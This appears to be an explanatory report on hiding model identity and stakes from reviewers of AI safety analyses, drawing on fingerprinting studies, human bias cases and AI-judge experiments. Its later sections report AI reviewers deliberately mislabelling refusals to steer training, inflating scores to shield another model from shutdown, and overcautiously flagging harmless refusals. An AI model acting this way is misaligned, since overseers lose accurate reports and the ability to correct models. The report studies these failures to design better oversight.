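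The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A trial compares two groups of patients, so if an assessor is equally lenient towards both, most of her leniency cancels out, and the 36% exaggeration is what remains. A panel judging a single safety analysis has no control group, so all of the reviewers' leniency affects the verdict. Comparing two models' approval rates is more like a drug trial, and a handful of changed verdicts could then reverse the ranking.

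Once a doctor no longer knows which patients received a drug, the main source of her bias is gone. But a model trained on people's approval, unlike a drug, can still mislead reviewers who don't know where a text came from, as Wen and colleagues found with their blinded readers and programmers. Knowing the source might even have helped those reviewers, because they could have checked the quotations first if they had known that the trained model tended to invent evidence.

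Peer review is a better comparison in this respect, since authors also write to persuade. But the 500 papers at the data-mining conference had 1,491 authors, while a developer's reviewers may see the work of only three or four leading models. They will know each model far better than a referee knows most authors, so they can more easily recognise one after the coordinator has removed its name. Reviewers who overrate a model will also skew the assessment of every analysis it writes in the same direction, whereas a referee who overrates one professor affects only a few papers a year.

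An advantage of having so few models is that each builds up a record much faster than a scientist does. Suppose that 90% of model A's analyses and 60% of model B's have proved sound, and that blind reviewers approve 80% of sound analyses and 40% of unsound ones, whichever model wrote them. An approved analysis then has a 95% chance of being sound if A wrote it and a 75% chance if B did.

But the decision-maker should count the record only once. Suppose a reviewer who can see A's name takes A's record into account and reports that she is 95% sure. A decision-maker who mistakes this for a blind opinion and adjusts it for the same record will end up more than 99% sure.

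## Can reviewers be kept from recognising which model wrote an output?

Hiding a model's name is useful only if the name would change what reviewers do and they can't work out the name themselves. A reviewer mainly learns from the name how often to expect the model to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people with such an expectation check answers.

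The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participant estimated how likely each of two possible answers was, read an answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and revised her estimate. She then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions.

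The online research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, though they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by agreeing with the model every time. Half of them also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the list brought no improvement.

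Many participants treated finding no contradictory evidence as support for the model. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when a non-expert has searched for 20 minutes.

The experiment had no comparison group that heard nothing about the model's accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of the expectation from the effect of reading a plausible answer. Hiding the model's name could stop reviewers from expecting more of one model than of another, but some expectation would remain because they would still know that an AI wrote the analysis and that AIs are often right.

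An earlier experiment suggests a precaution that doesn't depend on secrecy. Before 192 people discussed difficult questions with a model, half of them read arguments for both possible answers. According to a longer preprint of the same work, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), this gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. A coordinator could similarly send reviewers the safety analysis along with a case against it.

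Researchers can isolate the effect of a label by showing people the same text under different labels. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and attributed it to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. By contrast, Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, found that people rated advertising and campaign texts higher when they learned that a human expert had been involved, but no lower when they learned that an AI had. Both experiments compared humans with AI, so they don't measure how much more a reviewer would trust one named model than another.

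### How a hidden source leaks

A drug's side effects can unblind the patient, and also the doctor who rates her if she mentions them. Trialists can't remove a drug's side effect, but they can give the control group an active placebo, which causes the same one. Some older trials of antidepressants that dry the mouth used atropine, which also dries the mouth but isn't an antidepressant.

Referees can guess authors from the topic, the references or the way a paper builds on earlier work. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three software conferences to name the authors if they could. Depending on the conference, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often, but their guesses were no more accurate.

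A referee can now ask an AI to guess who wrote the paper she is reviewing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of research preprints that had appeared after its training data ended. It did best with people whose writing probably appeared often in that data.

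Models are even better at recognising AI text. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, the tested models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because some developers train their models on the output of others.

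A reviewer who wants to know which model wrote the safety analysis could therefore paste it into a chatbot and ask. The coordinator can forbid this but would struggle to detect it.

### The cues in the text

Before general-purpose models could do this, researchers trained programs for the task. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chatbots. It attributed 97.1% of new texts to the right chatbot. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used a much simpler classifier and about 800 prompts to tell eight models apart. Both teams then altered the texts to see which cues mattered:

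| Text given to the classifier | Sun and colleagues, five models (chance 20%) | Modarres and colleagues, eight models (chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| Formatting and punctuation removed | 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then formatting and punctuation removed | Not tested | 55.9% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | Not tested |

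When Modarres and colleagues removed formatting, they also cut the opening and closing words and put everything in lower case, which partly explains their larger drop. The difference between the two columns suggests that a better classifier with more examples can recover much of what a rewrite hides.

A classifier can often tell which model wrote an output from its layout alone. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only features such as headings, bold type and bullet points, their classifier was right 73.1% of the time. When they instead removed the formatting and shuffled the words, leaving mainly word choice to go on, it was right 88.9% of the time. Among the 2024 models they tested, ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The first word of an answer was often enough for the classifier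 to identify the model much more accurately than chance.

Telling models to write plainly or briefly doesn't keep their outputs from being recognised. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy in identifying which model wrote an output fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. With a limit of one paragraph and 100 words, it was 93.0%.

Versions of the same model are harder to tell apart. When choosing between two of Meta's Llama models, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right between 61% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blinding should therefore work better when a developer compares a new version of its model with the last one than with a competitor's model. But a new version trained to write in a noticeably different way could still stand out.

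### What practised readers notice

A reviewer who doesn't use a classifier has to rely on her own reading, and most people are poor at recognising AI text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell AI-written texts from human-written ones.

Practice makes a large difference to how well people recognise AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked nine people to sort articles into human and AI writing. The four who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI but also 52% of the human ones. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. A majority vote of these five was wrong on only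 1 of 300 articles, even though they had no training or feedback and some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found a similar ability in several languages. Its expert annotators were right 87.6% of the time across about 9,000 examples.

The practised readers looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while AI uses alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

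These studies asked people to tell AI writing from human writing, which is easier than telling one AI from another. But one of Russell and colleagues' five experts did better with one company's model than with another's. She relied heavily on a mental list of AI words and had never used Claude. When the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, she caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged no human articles. When they came from Claude, she caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. She seems to have learned how one company's models write. If so, a developer's reviewers, who read their own model's prose every day, may recognise that model more easily than any other.

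Reviewers may be able to guess which model wrote an output without recognising its style. If nine out of ten analyses they receive come from the developer's own model, a reviewer who always guesses that model will be right 90% of the time.

Recognising the source doesn't necessarily affect a reviewer's verdict. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and other people rated answers written by human therapists and by chatbots. They could tell the two apart well above chance, but how well they did this didn't predict their ratings. But these participants had less reason to favour one source than a reviewer whose employer built the model.

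If a reviewer favours one model and can sometimes recognise its work, hiding the names removes only part of her bias. Suppose she adds 10 points, on a 100-point scale, to any analysis she thinks that model wrote. With the names hidden, suppose she recognises its work 70% of the time and wrongly attributes another model's work to it 10% of the time. Its analyses then gain 7 points on average and the others gain 1, so blinding reduces its advantage from 10 points to 6.

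### Anonymous votes and blinded experts

Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, hides model identity on a large scale. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names, but it doesn't count the vote if the conversation had already revealed a model's identity, for example because a chatbot named itself or its developer.

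This rule covers self-naming but not style. In 2024, Arena's researchers found that longer answers and heavier formatting attracted votes, and they began to publish rankings that adjust for both. The adjustment corrects for a general preference for long, heavily formatted answers, but a voter can still recognise a favourite model by its phrasing and vote for it.

Regular voters also see the models' names after every vote, feedback that Russell and colleagues' experts never had. Some may use it deliberately. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. A coordinator who tells reviewers which model wrote each analysis as soon as they submit a verdict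 would likewise train them to recognise the models. To avoid this, she could wait until the end of a series of reviews, or tell only the decision-maker.

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is closer to the running example because experts do the grading. It tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a slide deck. Professionals from the same field compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by other professionals. In announcing the results, OpenAI said that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A grader who sees enough of these files could learn to associate a polished layout with one developer. OpenAI couldn't strip out the layout to prevent this, because a slide deck's quality depends partly on how it looks.

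### AI reviewers that favour their own work

An AI reviewer may be judging text that it or a related model wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all the answers to every question from best to worst. The answers were shown without names and in random order.

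The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven models. Because both ranks were for the same answer, a model couldn't appear biased just by writing good answers. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. All eight favoured their own work, by between 0.32 places for a Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

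The researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the models' names visible. Favouritism fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The names therefore can't have caused most of the favouritism, so hiding them could remove little of it.

The study doesn't show how much of this favouritism was a mistake, because doctors hadn't finished their own blinded review of the answers. An AI reviewer may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other reviewers did. Its reviews may simply reflect the same medical opinions as its answers.

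In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) gave an AI reviewer a passage and a question about it, and asked it to choose between its own answer and another model's, each with reasons. The questions had known answers, so Mahbub and Feng could identify mistakes. They were most interested in cases where the reviewer's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

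Replacing two words in an AI reviewer's own answer with synonyms made the reviewer less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. When its own answer was wrong, Mistral Small picked the right one 34% of the time, up from 27%, but still chose its own about two times in three. Three other models improved by about 3 points each.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether the synonyms had worked by making the answers worse. They had people compare 500 answers before and after the swap and found no difference in quality. The swaps also affected AI reviewers more when they judged their own answers than when they judged two answers by other models.

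Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the AI reviewer paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own words. They expected its favouritism to fall further, but it rose. The answers now differed mainly in what they said, which no rewrite can hide without changing the answer, and the AI reviewer preferred the one it agreed with.

Removing the label therefore still leaves cues in the output to which model wrote it. For AI reviewers, using models from other developers seems better than trying to disguise the output. Someone then has to know which model wrote the analysis so that they can exclude related models. In the running example, the decision-maker already knows this and could choose the AI reviewers, so the coordinator still wouldn't need to know the model's name.

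### Rewriting every output in one style

Giving every analysis the same style would be the equivalent of an active placebo. A coordinator could have a separate model rewrite them all before reviewers see them. She should choose one that wrote none of the analyses, since a model might change its own work least and so make it stand out.

Rewriting might also remove some tricks of persuasion. The models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval misled people partly with code that was hard to read, and a plainer version might have exposed the errors. But a rewriter can also turn a confused argument into a clear one, and reviewers would then approve reasoning that the original model never produced.

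Small changes of wording can change what a safety analysis claims. Suppose the original says, "We saw no unrequested deletions in 200 test runs." A rewriter might shorten this to "The agent does not delete files without being asked," which 200 runs can't establish. A reviewer who rejects the analysis for overclaiming would be blaming the original model for the rewriter's mistake. The opposite error is worse, because a rewriter that adds a sensible qualification could get an overconfident analysis approved.

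The rewrites that hide the source best also risk losing or distorting the most content. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, ordinary paraphrasing barely reduced recognition. Summarising reduced it much more, but a reviewer can't check a twenty-page analysis from a one-paragraph summary. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that a purpose-built rewriter can often make one model's text pass for another's, but they had to train it specifically to preserve the facts.

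For a single analysis, the coordinator should probably leave the wording unchanged and accept that some reviewers will recognise the model. The coordinator can still set a common template and length and delete names and file details, which takes little effort and removes the cues that anyone could spot.

Rewriting makes more sense when reviewers compare several models and a preference for one could decide the ranking. Someone outside the panel should check every claim, number and qualification in the rewritten version against the original. Mahbub and Feng's check on quality is a useful precedent, but they had changed only two words in a short answer, and checking twenty rewritten pages could take nearly as long as reviewing them. The coordinator should also keep the originals so that, if a reviewer rejects an analysis because of a particular sentence, the coordinator can find out whether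 the model wrote it.

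## Do verdicts change when reviewers know what depends on them?

The coordinator can also hide the stakes from reviewers. A reviewer can know that her colleagues' launch depends on her verdict without having anything to gain or lose herself. If her bonus depends on the launch, she also has a personal stake.

Knowledge of the stakes and a personal stake in the result need different remedies. The coordinator can keep reviewers from thinking about the launch by not mentioning it. Secrecy may even work on a reviewer whose bonus depends on one of the analyses, if she can't tell which one. But employees qualified to review a coding agent usually know when it is due out, so it is safer to choose reviewers whose bonuses don't depend on the result.

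Suppose a reviewer thinks the analysis has a probability *p* of being correct. Rejecting a correct analysis would do harm *C*, and approving an incorrect one would do harm *L*. If she wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible, she should approve when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *p* × *C*, which means when

> *p* > *L* / (*L* + *C*)

If a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection are equally bad, the reviewer approves anything she thinks is more likely correct than not. If she learns how much work her colleagues have put into the launch and decides that a wrongful rejection would be three times as bad as a wrongful approval, she needs to be only 25% sure that the output is correct. If she learns instead that the agent will run on a million computers and decides that a wrongful approval would be four times as bad, she needs to be 80% sure. A reviewer who is 60% sure would approve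 in the first two cases and reject in the third. A bonus that depends on the launch adds to *C*.

This is not irrational, but the decision-maker will also weigh the same harms, so they would count twice. The reviewer's probability should stay at 60% whatever the stakes are, which is a good reason to ask for a probability as well as a verdict. If the stakes change only the verdict, the reviewer has changed her standard of proof, but if they also change her probability, they have affected how she reads the evidence.

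### Exam markers who knew who would fail

For years, New York high-school teachers marked their own students' papers in the state's Regents exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues showed in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers systematically raised scores that fell just short of important cutoffs. This kind of manipulation creates a shortage of scores just below the pass mark and a surplus just above it, whereas honest marking should produce a fairly smooth spread. An earlier version of the paper estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

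Inflating a student's score by a few marks raised their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered their chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, so the inflation didn't always help them.

The teachers may have had a stake of their own, since a school might look better if more of its students passed. But the Fordham Institute's summary of the research, *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, quotes a suggestion from the research that schools may have had a "cultural norm" of sparing students the penalties for failing, such as having to retake the test. If so, the teachers were mostly acting on what they knew about the consequences for their students.

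The manipulation appeared to end soon after the authorities moved to central marking. Central markers presumably still knew how failing an exam affects a student, but they were no longer marking their own school's students. This suggests that general awareness of the stakes distorts judgment less than a tie to the person who will suffer the consequences. But central marking was one of a series of reforms, and the others may have helped end the manipulation.

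The manipulation also depended on teachers knowing the cutoff, because otherwise they couldn't tell which students were borderline. In the running example, the decision-maker might release the agent only if the reviewers' average probability is above 80%. If the coordinator doesn't tell them that threshold, a reviewer whose estimate is 76% won't know that raising it a few points could change the decision.

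### Forensic examiners and auditors

Forensic science provides cleaner evidence that information alone can change an expert's verdict, although most of the information studied isn't about stakes. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They falsely said the prints were from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings, but told the examiners to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three examiners said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by his original verdict.

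The examiners had nothing to gain by changing their minds, so what they knew seems to have affected their verdicts. But the story gave them the supposedly correct answer, not the consequences of their own answers. The experiment also can't show how common such reversals are, because it had only five examiners and no comparison group that looked again without hearing the story.

A DNA case that Dror and Greg Hampikian described in 2011 is a closer example of reviewers knowing the stakes. Prosecutors in Georgia had a deal with one suspect in a rape to testify against the others, but they could use his testimony only if other evidence supported it. The two analysts on the case knew this and concluded that they could not exclude another suspect as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background, to 17 other analysts. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called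 the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The original analysts knew both that the case might depend on their answer and that a witness had accused this man. Either fact could have influenced them, and two analysts are too few for a good comparison.

By contrast, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of having a stake. Industrial plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) left about half of 473 plants with this system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements as a check. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

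Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in both groups knew what a bad reading could mean for the plant, so knowing the stakes can't explain the difference. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from changing who paid the auditors, because the new system also made it more likely that someone would catch a false report.

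None of this human evidence isolates the effect of knowing the stakes. The exam markers knew the stakes and had ties to the students, the forensic examiners also learned something about the likely answer, and the auditors had a financial interest. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to describe different consequences to human reviewers with no interest in the result, and change nothing else.

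### Telling an AI reviewer what its verdict will do

This experiment is easier to run on AI reviewers, because they can judge the same output several times without remembering their earlier verdicts. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used three models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. All three are well behind the best current models.

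Each AI reviewer labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses came in four kinds:

- Correct responses were safe and helpful, such as a guide to household chemicals with proper warnings.
- "Incorrect" responses were subtly harmful. One described the same chemical reactions but left out the warnings.
- Refusals declined to answer.
- "Jailbroken" responses were openly harmful.

In the baseline condition, the reviewer's instructions didn't mention consequences. In the other three, they added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently removed from use, or that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

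Gupta and colleagues report that the average share of responses labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the reviewer and the condition. The largest effect they highlight is for DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when given the sentence about millions of users, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150. The researchers had expected that sentence to make reviewers stricter. They speculate that training on human preferences has left models inclined to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high.

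The main statistical argument for general leniency rests on a count. For two of the three benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, the experiment produced 72 comparisons with the baseline, and the paper states that 58 of them ran in the lenient direction. The full results in its appendix give different numbers:

| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
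| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Even if the unchanged results count as lenient, as they do in the paper, the total is 56. But they shouldn't count. Six of the ten come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals, and Qwen had labelled no refusals unsafe in the baseline, so those verdicts could not become more lenient.

The comparisons also aren't independent, although the paper's test assumes they are. The results for retraining, removal and deployment share one baseline, so if a reviewer labeled unusually many responses unsafe in the baseline run, all three results would look more lenient. Averaging each set of three leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are more lenient, five are stricter and two are unchanged. Nearly all of the remaining imbalance comes from HarmBench, where 11 are more lenient and none are stricter. On WildGuard, six are more lenient and five are stricter.

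The effect is also smaller than the paper reports. Its averages are supposed to cover both benchmarks, but the three for Qwen are identical to those for HarmBench alone. Recalculating the nine averages from the appendix gives a range of 0.3 to 2.6 points and an overall mean of about 1.6. The mean shift is 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

The stakes may not have caused this effect. In the baseline condition, the reviewer's instructions were one short sentence calling it a helpful assistant. The other conditions added the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and two sentences about an official evaluation. Any official-sounding addition might make these models a little more lenient, which would explain why opposite consequences often had the same effect. A fairer baseline would have added irrelevant text of the same length and tone, perhaps about how the programme files its results.

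Some of the leniency made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen wrongly labelled 10.0% of HarmBench's correct responses unsafe in the baseline, but 7.3% in each of the other conditions. Verdicts shifted most on the subtly harmful responses, which were ambiguous by design, so there is no agreed answer to measure the reviewers against. The clearest mistakes are failures to flag openly harmful responses, and the share of those responses judged unsafe fell by about 1.5 points on average.

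The third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of ordinary questions, and Gupta and colleagues left it out of the count of 72. DeepSeek-R1's results there are close to useless, because the appendix has only 9 to 13 of a possible 80 verdicts in some categories and none in others. The model's largest change, from 70% unsafe to 40%, is a difference of about three responses.

### Can the reasoning reveal the influence?

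Gupta and colleagues also claim that DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the consequences in its reasoning for any of the 4,560 verdicts it gave under the three conditions with stakes. If that is right, reading an AI reviewer's reasoning would not reveal whether the stakes had affected its verdict. But the claim rests on an automatic search for a short list of words and phrases, including "retrain", "decommission", "production", "consequence" and "I need to be careful". The search would miss reasoning such as "this is a critical audit, so I should be fair to the model".

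The complete absence of matches is also odd, and the search may not have worked as intended. Many of the responses concerned dangerous chemicals and other harms, and a model discussing them would probably write "consequence" or "production" now and then, even if it ignored its instructions. The number of verdicts is uncertain as well, since those listed for DeepSeek-R1 in the appendix add up to 3,460.

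Other AI reviewers have mentioned the stakes openly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed AI reviewers 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions were to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others were to help with surveillance of citizens. The reviewers had to say whether the model had followed its instructions. It hadn't, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

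In the standard version, the AI reviewer's instructions said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour, so an honest label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 85.6%.

Lynch and colleagues then reversed the consequence, so that the compliant label would be used to discourage behaviour. Wrong answers fell to 3.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.7% for Mythos Preview. Both versions describe a training process and attach a penalty to a label, so the difference must come from which label carries the penalty. A preference for another Claude model's text cannot explain it, because the transcripts were the same. Gupta and colleagues' experiment lacks this comparison.

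In one case, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", but it answered "compliant" to avoid what the non-compliant label would teach future models. In terms of the formula, its assessment of the evidence didn't change.

Some of these AI reviewers may have had something like a stake. Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote that the label would train future versions of itself, but at other times objected only that the label would discourage refusals of harmful requests. The instructions said that the developer's future models would learn from the labels, but didn't say whether these included the reviewer's own successors. The experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer was protecting itself or behaviour it approves of.

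Models from other developers gave the wrong label much less often, at rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. These results don't show that these models are safer reviewers in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important and didn't search equally hard for issues that might influence the others.

Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7% when Lynch and colleagues spelled out that any refusal or delay counted as non-compliant, however ethical the reason. But 75.6% of its answers then had no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. A coordinator would notice the missing labels. Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time under the same rule.

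In another test, with the original looser rule, the researchers added an official option to decline. The Claude reviewers then declined in most of their answers and never gave the correct label. Even with that option, Opus 4.8 returned the wrong label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7% of the time.

Removing the sentence about consequences reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 27.8%. Its instructions still described it as part of a training process, so it could guess that the labels would be used for training, though not how. In the reasoning that Lynch and colleagues checked, the reviewers usually relied on a loophole unrelated to the stakes, arguing that a model that refuses for ethical reasons is following a higher instruction. A coordinator who hides the stakes therefore still has to write a clear question.

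Reading the reasoning can therefore expose some AI reviewers that act on the stakes. Reasoning that shows no sign of this doesn't prove that a reviewer ignored the stakes, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it.

### Inflating a score to keep another model running

A safety analysis can also determine whether the model that wrote it stays in use. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied whether AI reviewers would protect a model in that position. In one grading scenario, an AI reviewer marked 20 pieces of another model's work against an answer key, knowing that a score below a set threshold would lead to that model's shutdown. The work was bad enough to fail. In a second scenario, the reviewer graded a year of financial results from A to C. The results showed steady losses, which merited a C under the guidelines, and that grade would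 also trigger a shutdown.

AI reviewers sometimes inflated another model's scores, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, after calculating that this would lift the score above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process.

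These reviewers had information about a past relationship as well as the stakes. Some had records of a cooperative partner with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, and others had records of an uncooperative one with a score of 2.1. Across all their scenarios, Potter and colleagues found that models protected even uncooperative partners, but did more for cooperative ones. The threatened shutdown was the same in both cases, so the extra protection must come from the relationship. Similarly, the exam markers seem to have cared most about students from their own school. A coordinator therefore has a reason to withhold from an AI reviewer any record of its earlier work with the model it is judging.

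Other researchers repeated the experiments in 2026 with five of the eight models. The pattern held in most scenarios, but the size of the effect sometimes differed. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points away. The original team reran Gemini 3 Flash and also got results that differed from its published ones, perhaps because Google had changed the model. These comparisons cover other forms of protection as well as grading, so they give little indication of how much a score is likely to rise.

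The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The four AI reviewers tested this way showed no significant difference in how they treated humans and AI systems. Their leniency therefore seems more like reluctance to cause a serious loss to anyone they have worked with than loyalty to other AIs in particular. However, the employee was fictional, and the models may have detected this.

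### Leniency or overcaution?

Leniency is common in these studies partly because of what the researchers chose to test. In most of them, the strict verdict has a visible victim, such as a student who fails, a model that is shut down or an employee who is fired, so a reviewer who wants to avoid doing harm will be lenient. In the formula's terms, the study has made *C* more prominent to reviewers than *L*.

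With the coding agent, either verdict could lead to harm. If the coordinator mentions that 40 colleagues will lose their bonuses, a reviewer is likely to think about the harm from rejecting the analysis. The same reviewer is likely to think about the harm from approving it if the coordinator instead mentions that a similar agent wiped a hospital's files last month.

Lynch and colleagues' reversal is the best evidence that whether verdicts become stricter or more lenient depends on which verdict has the unwelcome consequence. The deployment condition in Gupta and colleagues' experiment should have worked similarly, since it attached the possible danger to a favourable verdict. On HarmBench, however, nine results were more lenient and only two were stricter. On WildGuard, six were stricter, three were more lenient and three were unchanged, which is closer to what the researchers had originally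 predicted.

The clearest overcaution in these results is on MT-Bench, the benchmark left out of the main count. All three AI reviewers labelled more of its refusals unsafe in every condition that mentioned stakes. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 55.0% to 66.3% when its instructions said that low-scoring models would be removed. A refusal to answer an ordinary question can't hurt anyone, and Gupta and colleagues count every such label as an error. The reviewers rejected more than half of the refusals even in the baseline, so they were probably using "unsafe" to mean something like "unhelpful". Still, mentioning stakes made them harsher towards the refusals and mostly milder towards subtly flawed answers to the same questions.

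Good evidence from human reviewers is harder to find. The fingerprint examiners might be an example, since a reminder of a famous false match could make anyone reluctant to declare another, but they were also told that the match was false. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but rarely notices when they delay a useful one. That caution would come from having a personal stake in the decision. A reviewer of safety analyses might feel the same pressure if her name appears on approvals but not on rejections.

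Stakes can also split a panel that agrees about the evidence. Suppose all three reviewers think the analysis has a 60% chance of being correct. One is worried about the launch and approves anything above 25%. Another thinks approving a wrong analysis is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and so approves anything above 50%. The third is worried about customers' files and wants to be 80% sure. The decision-maker receives two approvals and a rejection, and may order another week of technical work when the reviewers disagree only about how bad each mistake would be. If she had asked for probabilities, she would have seen that they agreed about the evidence.

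A developer that tests its reviewers only on analyses with planted errors could easily mistake overcaution for vigilance. Reviewers who reject everything will get a perfect score, so telling reviewers about the dangers can seem to make them more accurate when it has only made them stricter. To tell the difference, the developer also has to include analyses it knows to be sound and count how many of those the reviewers reject.

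## What is lost when reviewers do not know the stakes?

A reviewer who doesn't know the stakes can't tell how sure she ought to be before she approves an output. Let *B* be the benefit of approving a sound output, *L* the loss from approving a faulty one, and *p* the probability that the output is sound. With the harm of a wrongful rejection written as the benefit it forgoes, the earlier rule for weighing two harms is to approve only when

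> *p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose *B* is 1. If the coding agent will run on a few test machines and a faulty safety analysis would do 9 units of harm, the bar is 0.90. If the agent will run in hospitals and a faulty analysis would do 99 units of harm, the bar is 0.99. An analysis with a 95% chance of being sound meets the bar for the test machines but not for the hospitals. Approving it is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average for the test machines, and 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 for the hospitals.

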